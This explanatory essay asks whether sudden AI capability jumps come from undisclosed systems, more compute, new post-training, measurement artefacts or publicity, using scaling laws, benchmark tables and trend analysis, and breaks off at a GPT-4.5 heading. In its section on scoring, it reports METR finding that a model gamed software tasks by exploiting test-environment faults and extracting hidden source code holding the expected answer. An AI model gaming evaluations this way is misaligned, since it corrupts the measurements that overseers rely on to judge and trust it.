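# Sudden jumps in AI capability: hidden new systems or scaled and reworked older models

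## The competing explanations and what each one predicts

A capability jump is a gain between one AI system and the next that is larger than the earlier trend on the same measure predicts. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write prose, code or mathematical proofs. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish only part of how they build these models, so outsiders have to infer the cause of a jump, and they disagree. Some credit bigger computers, years of accumulated research or new training on an existing model. Others suspect publicity or a system the developer has kept private.

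A case from 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI staff had been testing their models on open mathematics problems for more than a year. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that groundbreaking results began to arrive once the company upgraded to one particular model. They include a claimed solution to a famous problem about fluid motion, which OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They also include claimed results on 372 of roughly 4,000 other problems, as counted in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

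To explain what changed with the upgrade, Pachocki points to the new model's better predictions of text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), accepts his account of events but doubts that better prediction explains the better mathematics, because almost everything about these models improves over time and the two could arrive together without one causing the other. Differences in the amount of computation spent on each problem make the cause even harder to identify. A group of about 10,000 AI agents produced the fluid-motion proof, whereas OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average later result at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

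### How a developer makes a model

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The developer splits a very large body of text and code into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the model, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. The knowledge cut-off is the date of the latest text in the training data.

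To judge how well pretraining has gone, developers measure the pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity: the average error of the model's next-token predictions on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the evaluator looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm, repeats this for every token in the test text and averages the results:

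log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens. A probability of 0.5 for the correct token adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, so lower is better. Pachocki says the model behind the mathematics results had a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 47% for the correct token.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to reason, use tools or follow instructions. Many developers then train the base model further on newer or selected data, such as recent documents or worked solutions. This step, called mid-training, can move the knowledge cut-off forward without a new pretraining run.

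Post-training is all the later training of a base model. In one part, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In another, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* observes that mathematics suits this method because answers are right or wrong. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data, in which the developer uses computation to generate many attempts, an automatic checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to produce more like them. This works only if the model already has some chance of reaching a correct solution, since otherwise the checker has nothing to pick. Reinforcement learning also tends to lengthen the chain of thought, the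 intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

At release the developer sets a price and usually adds a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and files and runs it repeatedly until a task is done. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. Pachocki separates the process into two parts, creating a capable predictor and then drawing out its latent abilities, though he concedes that newer methods blur the line between them. Much of the argument over capability jumps is about which of these two parts produced the gain.

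### Checkpoints, branches and models held back

At any point in this sequence, engineers can save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights from which further training can start. OpenAI used two checkpoints in its work on the fluid-motion problem, moving its agents to a further trained version of the internal model when it became available partway through. A developer can also give copies of one checkpoint different courses of post-training, or return to a base model a year later with a better method. Developers choose version numbers themselves, so the numbers are not a reliable way to tell which model was built on which. Outsiders can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether its developer built it on a given earlier model, which is called an ancestry test.

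Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so two models can be related without sharing weights. The model that supplies the outputs, called the teacher, may be the developer's own larger model or a competitor's. Some developers avoid distillation on principle. Microsoft AI (2026) says it built its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch because it considers imitated intelligence quicker to acquire but harder to steer.

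Finally, a developer can train a model without offering it to the public. Such a model is unreleased, whether or not anyone outside knows about it. An undisclosed system is an unreleased model, or a training method, whose existence the developer has not made public. News coverage often mixes the terms. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) calls OpenAI's mathematics model "hidden", although OpenAI had announced it a month earlier. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* more exactly describes a model as "not available to the public".

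### The explanations

The jump may be an artefact of measurement. Many tests give credit only for complete success, which often takes several steps in a row. In *What I learned this week*, his notes of April 2026, Patel applies this to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that seemed to leap ahead at hacking. He suggests that earlier models could find single flaws in software, while Mythos could link five of them into a working attack. If each of five steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds in about 3% of attempts. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds in about 33%, so a moderate improvement in each step produces a tenfold gain overall. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly even while loss falls smoothly. It is also hard to forecast which ability will come next. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) note that researchers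 understand how pretraining loss scales much better than how mathematical problem-solving does. A new harness or a larger number of allowed attempts can produce a similar illusion when the tester does not hold it constant.

More training compute and better pretraining would produce a real jump in capability by ordinary means. The developer trains a larger model on more data, or finds a recipe that gets more from each operation. Either can happen without the other. The start-up Magic, for example, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that, by its own measurements, its recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute of the leading open base models.

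An old base model with new post-training could look just as striking from outside. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a model can improve a great deal while its pretraining loss stays the same. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspects that new post-training explains the accelerations at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic began later.

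Research may also mature over years and reach a product all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes this as the null hypothesis for OpenAI's recent progress: the company fixed its trouble with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and began using idle computing capacity. gw criticises Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis published by the evaluation non-profit METR, for omitting this possibility. A newer version of the explanation attributes part of the progress to AI systems, which laboratories now use to write code and run experiments. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR's researchers think such use could explain most of this year's acceleration at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes between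 progress that quickens because AI supplies more research labour and progress that quickens because the research itself has become easier, as when reinforcement learning opened up a new source of gains.

The publicity explanation requires no technical change. In February 2026, orange_puff, a user of the forum Hacker News, asked in *Ask HN* what lay behind a sudden surge in AI coding ability. One reply blamed a marketing campaign over the holidays and denied any big jump. Another described predictable growth that had finally become good enough for people to notice. Publicity can also exaggerate a real gain, because the developer decides which successes to announce, when, and in how much detail. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs.

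The last explanation, an undisclosed system, usually circulates as the claim that a laboratory has "something secret". This can mean a hidden model, which outsiders do not know exists, or a hidden method, a technique they do not know about. A model produced by a hidden method may still be on public sale.

An unreleased model is weak evidence that a laboratory has discovered anything new, because the laboratory may have built it by plain scaling. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis about Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had promised but not released. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic finished the model but kept it back, and used it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this, since large models cost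 more to run. It charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If the claim is right, Sonnet's users benefited from a model they had never seen, which Anthropic had built by applying more computation to a familiar recipe.

The claim that leading models contain some unpublished technique is close to trivial. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that laboratories treat even their pretraining metrics as trade secrets, and it would be surprising if any leading model contained no such technique. The stronger claim, which is worth testing, is that a single hidden technique, unlike anything in the open literature, accounts for most of a jump in capability.

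### What each explanation predicts

Training compute and pretraining loss are the most direct evidence for separating these explanations, but developers seldom publish either. A later knowledge cut-off suggests a new base model, though mid-training can also move the date. Price and speed roughly indicate a model's size, because a larger model costs more per token. Longer chains of thought raise the cost of an answer but not the price per token.

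Independent tests show whether a gain holds outside the developer's own conditions and how many kinds of task it covers. One broad measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Reinforcement learning should help most on tasks where a program can check the answer, while better pretraining should help on nearly all tasks.

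How quickly rivals catch up is a subtler clue. Patel argues that competitors can distil data from a public product but not training tricks or details of a model's design, so a quick catch-up suggests that data drove the gain. He guesses that a trillion tokens might capture most of what a leading model can do, which would cost $25 million at $25 per million tokens. Competitors cannot distil from a model that its developer has not released.

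The table lists what to expect if each explanation alone accounted for a jump. The entries are inferences from the mechanisms above.

| Explanation | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Knowledge cut-off | Price and speed | Independent tests | Rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact of measurement | On trend | On trend | No prediction | Same per token; dearer per task if the test allowed more attempts | Jump shrinks with partial credit, or with equal harness and budget | Soon, by passing the same threshold |
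| More compute and better pretraining | Sharp rise, or a smaller one with a more efficient recipe | Sharp fall | Later | Dearer and slower if the model is larger | Gains across most subjects | Once they have similar hardware or recipes |
| Old base model, new post-training | Little or no new pretraining; more reinforcement learning | Unchanged, or slightly lower after mid-training | Unchanged, or later after mid-training | Same per token; longer answers | Largest gains in checkable subjects; ancestry test matches the older model | Within months, partly by distillation |
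| Matured research, lately with AI help | Rises less than capability does | Falls faster than compute alone predicts | Later if the base model is new | Same or cheaper for a given ability | Gains continue over several models | Slowly if the research is unpublished |
| Publicity | On trend | On trend | No prediction | No change | No jump outside the developer's own showcase | Already level |
| Undisclosed system: hidden model | Large use of computing power with no matching release | Lower than that of any released model, but unpublished | No prediction for released models | A released student model is cheap for its ability | Student strong for its size; no tests of the teacher | Slowly, until release |
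| Undisclosed system: hidden method | Too little to explain the gain | Lower than known recipes reach at that compute, if the method concerns pretraining | No prediction | No prediction | Gain is real, but known methods do not reproduce it | Slowly, until the method leaks or others find it |

The rows for matured research and for a hidden method are hard to tell apart because several years of unpublished improvements amount to a hidden method with many parts. A single secret breakthrough would differ in its timing, appearing as an abrupt break that no earlier work at the company foreshadowed. Several causes can also contribute to the same jump. A developer might pretrain a larger model, apply better reinforcement learning to it and then announce only its most impressive results. The evidence would then match parts of three rows but no single row completely.

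## When the jump lies in the measurement

Small gains in reliability matter even more in long tasks than in the five-step hacking attack described earlier. Suppose a programming task has 50 independent steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets 95% of its steps right finishes about 8% of such tasks, and a model that gets 99% right finishes about 61%. A user would see a model that nearly always fails replaced by one that succeeds more often than not, although accuracy on each step rose by only four percentage points.

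The same arithmetic determines how long a task a model can manage. If p is the reliability of each step, the number of steps at which success falls to one half is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that must get every step right has a 50% chance of completing about 14 steps if its accuracy per step is 95%, 69 steps at 99% and 690 steps at 99.9%. METR uses the same threshold in its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes this growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. In the step calculation, a model that errs on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five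 errors succeeds as often as one that errs on 1% and repairs none.

The calculation shows only that gradual improvement could produce a sudden jump in scores. To find out whether a particular jump happened this way, a tester needs results for the separate steps or a scoring rule that gives partial credit.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when 450 of them compiled BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks for language models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts that scores on most tasks rose smoothly as models grew, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 failed at three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion parameters could do it. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion. In August 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called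 abilities "emergent" if they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argued that nobody could predict them from the smaller models' results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University answered in 2023 that the scoring rule had created the jump. The addition test counted only perfect answers, so a model that got each of three digits right 60% of the time would fail nearly four sums in five. When the researchers scored each digit separately, they found that accuracy improved gradually with model size. They also noted that having too few test questions can have the same effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% will score zero more often than not.

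Several researchers told Quanta that this did not settle the matter. Wei said that for arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps persist even with continuous metrics and on single-step tasks.

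In a later reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of model size. When they held the training data and architecture fixed, models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, after which performance began to improve. The threshold remained when they used continuous metrics. If this result holds generally, a laboratory could see a new ability appear fairly abruptly even while its pretraining loss falls smoothly.

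The Stanford group is still right to caution that a sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change in the model. Their wider claim, that emergence disappears once the metric is right, looks too strong. Wei's point also holds for anyone using the model, since a sum with two correct digits out of three is useless.

Public releases make the problem worse. Researchers in this dispute could compare many model sizes, but the public sees only the models a developer releases. If capability rises steeply but continuously between one release and the next, outsiders see a sudden jump, even though the developer's engineers may have seen the steps in between.

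### Comparing a jump with a trend

The research group AI Impacts worked out a way to express in years how far a gain exceeds the earlier trend. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, a discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

size = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

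Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate at 10 to 100 years and large above that. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

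AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty of them contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 contained a large and robust one. Of the 63 events that caused discontinuities, only ten caused large and robust ones. These figures are closer to an upper bound than to an average, because the group picked technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, did not put error rates more than ten years ahead of the trend, though the group had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison. Chess programs' ratings also showed no such discontinuity between 1984 and 2018.

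Some of the historical leaps were real changes in the technology. Nuclear weapons relied on newly discovered physics and matched about 7,000 years of earlier progress in one step. Others resemble the addition test. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the record reflected years of gradual gains in speed all at once.

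Even when a leap is real, its measured size depends on which past growth trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. Grace notes that naval ships had been growing along an accelerating, roughly hyperbolic curve, and compared with that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a similar calculation for recent AI models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis put the recent rate at about 15. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 on 23 April 2026. Epoch later gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, a score of 167. By this measure Astra was not a jump, because its gain of 5.3 points in 133 days is within the 5.1 to 5.5 points expected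 at those rates.

The answer changes with the starting point, however.

| Starting model | ECI | Days before Astra | Gain to Astra | Gain predicted at 14 to 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, the record holder in April | 161.7 | 133 | 5.3 | 5.1 to 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5, standard version | 158.7 | 133 | 8.3 | 5.1 to 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June | 162.5 | 86 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 3.5 |
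| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship | 161.1 | 56 | 5.9 | 2.1 to 2.3 |

A customer who moved from Sol to Astra saw more than twice the predicted gain, partly because Sol had scored about two points below the trend on release. Epoch fitted the trend only to models that set a record on release, so it is fairer to compare Astra with the previous record holder or, better still, with the trend line itself. The line, fitted to models released up to June, was at 165.3 on the day of Astra's release. Astra scored 1.7 points higher, a level the trend would have reached about six weeks later. That score was within the range of 162.0 to 170.8 that Epoch had predicted for the next record holder with 90% probability.

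Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro on the index is almost six points wide, more than the whole gain to Astra. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by two points in an earlier edition of the table but is slightly behind it in the later one. A statistical model determines the spacing of the points, so a straight line on the index does not prove that ability grows at a steady rate.

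### Steep rises on single benchmarks

Scores on individual tests rose much more sharply over the same months. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, places a model in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra reached 62.7% under the benchmark's standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls the model "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

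The percentage scale accounts for some of the drama. Statisticians who combine tests often assume that the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve. Epoch uses this form for its mathematics index:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If θ rises steadily, the score barely moves at first, then climbs quickly, then flattens as it nears 100%. Such a curve is easier to follow in odds than in percentages. GPT-5.5's score corresponds to odds of about 1 to 250, Sol's to 1 to 12, and Astra's to 5 to 3, so the odds rose about 20-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about 20-fold again from Sol to Astra.

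That calculation suggests that the climb had started before Astra, but it doesn't prove it. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success, and three points are too few to establish a trend. Progress was also very fast, with the odds multiplying by 20 twice in under five months.

On other tests the improvement was smaller, or Astra did worse. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra against 65.7% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Astra's rate of false answers on a knowledge benchmark fell from 92% to 51% while its results on banking support and scientific programming got worse. At launch Astra scored 61 on the firm's overall index, the same as Sol. After revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points ahead. Anyone who chooses the benchmark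 after seeing the results can present the same model as a leap, a modest improvement or a disappointment.

### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

A model can fit the recent trend even when the trend itself has become steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

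Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others included a line with at most one bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and two straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write a long chain of thought before answering) and one for all other models.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch compared the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each one to the early releases, measured the error in predicting the next six months, then added another observation and repeated. The pair of lines forecast best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the older line, a one-off jump, and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2 the single straight line forecast best,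 which means no acceleration.

Epoch's later ECI figures, which run to September 2026, suggest a one-off jump of about 4.7 points. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate of six points a year. The new line is also steeper, so it gained a similar amount again over the next seven months or so. Grace found the same pattern in superconductors, where a surprising new family of materials raised the record temperature sharply and then kept it rising much faster than before.

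Epoch could not say exactly how fast progress has become. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves forecast well too, so the April study cannot rule out that progress is still speeding up. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch's earlier analysis looked for a single change of pace and placed it in April 2024 for the ECI, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and in October 2024 for METR's horizon. One possible reason for the early ECI date is that the fitted line could change slope but not jump, so a jump in the data would make the slope change too early.

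The study also cannot isolate a cause, because heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and longer chains of thought all arrived within a few months of one another. The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and where developers have worked hardest, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it first appears. WeirdML V2 might be the exception because developers have not trained for its conditions, or because Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

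### One model, several scores

On the day Astra came out, ARC Prize published a second ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9% for the model. Only the harness had changed. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With these features on, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none. In the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and most of those runs cost more.

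OpenAI had found the same effect in July. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize wants one minimal interface for every company's models, and believes that a future human-level AI should be able to handle it. Both positions are reasonable, and either harness can measure a jump as long as the tester uses the same one before and after.

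Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison. With the memory features on for both models, Sol scores 38.3% and Astra nearly 100%, although the two figures come from different sets of games. Astra's gain is large in both of these comparisons, but the difference in harness made it look larger in the headlines.

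Smaller discrepancies are routine. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. OpenAI first listed a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 87.8% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, then at 78%, and then at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the difficulty was what to count as success. METR (2026) tested the model on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the problem. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

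| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every seven months, that difference amounts to more than two and a half years of progress, and it comes entirely from the choice of how to mark the same attempts. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

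METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. To judge whether Sol was a major advance, it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Sol's ECI score, slightly below the record at the time, supports that conclusion. But an evaluator who uses the trend to fill a gap in the measurements will tend to miss a real departure from the trend.

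## More computing power and more efficient training

When a gain is real, the plainest explanation is that the developer spent more computation on pretraining. Researchers can predict fairly well what this buys. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used formula, or scaling law, for pretraining loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Researchers fit the other constants to experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows, so a developer who enlarges only one of them soon gains very little.

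Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much as the prediction itself. If the developer divides extra compute C sensibly between a larger model and more data, the law reduces to

L = E + k / C^γ

The exponent γ is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured it at 0.093 and cited other estimates of up to 0.154. At those values, ten times the compute removes 19% to 30% of the reducible loss, the part above E. Suppose E is 1.9 and a model's loss is 2.90. With an exponent of 0.093, three successive tenfold increases in compute bring the loss down to 2.71, 2.55 and 2.43, with each increase lowering it slightly less than the one before.

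A small fall in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. Magic reports that about ten times more compute lowered its model's loss on worked solutions to mathematics problems by 9%, from 0.647 to 0.587 bits per byte of text. It also reports that, after a short course of reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 31% of a set of unseen competition problems and the larger one solved 72%. Magic measured reinforcement learning as a share of each model's pretraining compute, so the larger model may also have had more of it.

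### Why computing power arrives in steps

The scaling law would produce gradual progress if developers raised compute a little every month, but they build clusters of chips and start large training runs one at a time. Epoch AI explained in an early 2025 essay that a cluster often costs about ten times as much as a training run, because chips last for years and a run takes only months. A $300 million run therefore needs at least $3 billion of hardware. Even xAI, which built unusually fast, needed four months to bring 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips online.

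Developers also have a reason to delay a much larger training run, because training methods keep improving and the same compute will produce a better model next year than it does today. In the meantime, a laboratory can use its compute for experiments, smaller models and serving customers. Eventually the larger run becomes worth more than further work on the old models, and the laboratory commits to it.

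GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about ten times the compute of earlier models. For almost two years afterwards, the leading models stayed close to that level. Epoch AI calculated that a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 17 months of improvements in training methods, assuming these double efficiency every five months, which is at the high end of its estimates. Users get this gain all at once when the model is released.

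In early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to go well beyond GPT-4's level. It used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 and was far better, but it was only somewhat better than rivals that had used about a tenth of its compute. Epoch AI concluded that xAI's training methods were less efficient than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and recommended comparing models from the same laboratory to isolate the effect of scale. Even so, some of Grok 3's gain over Grok 2 probably came from xAI catching up in methods.

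### The "secret sauce" regression

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation, in which y is the score after correction for guessing:

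ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period and developer terms are fixed effects, which are separate constants for each member of a group. OpenAI's constant, for example, absorbs anything that affects all of its models equally, such as good data or skilled engineers, even though nobody has measured those things. Ten major developers have their own constants, and the rest share three. The period constants absorb improvements that spread through the whole industry. With both sets of constants included, β mostly reflects how larger models compare with smaller ones from the same developer and period.

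The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing a fixed effect by β converts it into an equivalent increase in compute. Over the period, improvements in methods shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from each operation as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same developer, compute efficiency differed by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

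Mertens and colleagues compared the best frontier model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last period, GPT-4.5. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80% to 90%. Below the frontier, developers' own techniques mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and company techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to that reduction. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half was not explained by compute, period or developer.

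### How firm the frontier result is

The data end before most of the disputed jumps. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because they lacked figures for the compute those models use while answering. Their compute formula counts training tokens, so it does not capture reinforcement learning. When they put the reasoning models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

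Leaving out reasoning models also changes which model counts as the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but uses a different scale, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 scores 2.28. GPT-4.5, the best model in the regression, was therefore not the best available.

The compute figures for closed models are another weakness. For 16 of these models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If each chip ran at 35% to 40% of a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, the run took between 1.1 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, 7 to 37 times less than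 the figure Mertens and colleagues used.

The difference matters because the regression estimates compute's contribution from these figures. The table shows the share of GPT-4.5's log-odds gain over Llama 2 70B that the extra compute would account for. The last column uses the smaller β of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found for the larger half of the major developers' models.

| Compute used for GPT-4.5 | Share with β = 0.79 | Share with β = 0.47 |
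|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (Mertens and colleagues) | 115% | 68% |
| 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP (high end of the hardware estimate) | 89% | 53% |
| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP (low end of the hardware estimate) | 66% | 39% |

A share above 100% means that other factors pulled the score down. The calculation is rough, since correcting the other closed models would also change β. But it shows that compute could plausibly account for anywhere from two fifths to all of the gain.

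Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models and still found that scale contributed most at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, whose training compute they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. That looks too high. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Magic counts only the active parameters, and by that method DeepSeek's later V4 Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, less than a sixth of the figure for V3. If V3 needed no more than V4 Pro, extra compute accounts for less than half of V3's gain over Llama 2.

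The estimated effect of compute may also include the effects of other advantages of rich laboratories, because a fixed effect removes only what stays constant. A company whose revenue grows can buy chips, hire researchers, pay for better data and run more experiments in the same year, and the regression will attribute much of the resulting improvement to compute. The regression also cannot settle whether the leading companies have secret techniques that give them an advantage. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but its standard error is nearly as large as the effect, and the estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise.

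Compute was probably the largest single cause of capability gains in frontier non-reasoning models up to early 2025. The figure of 80% to 90% is much more precise than the evidence supports.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

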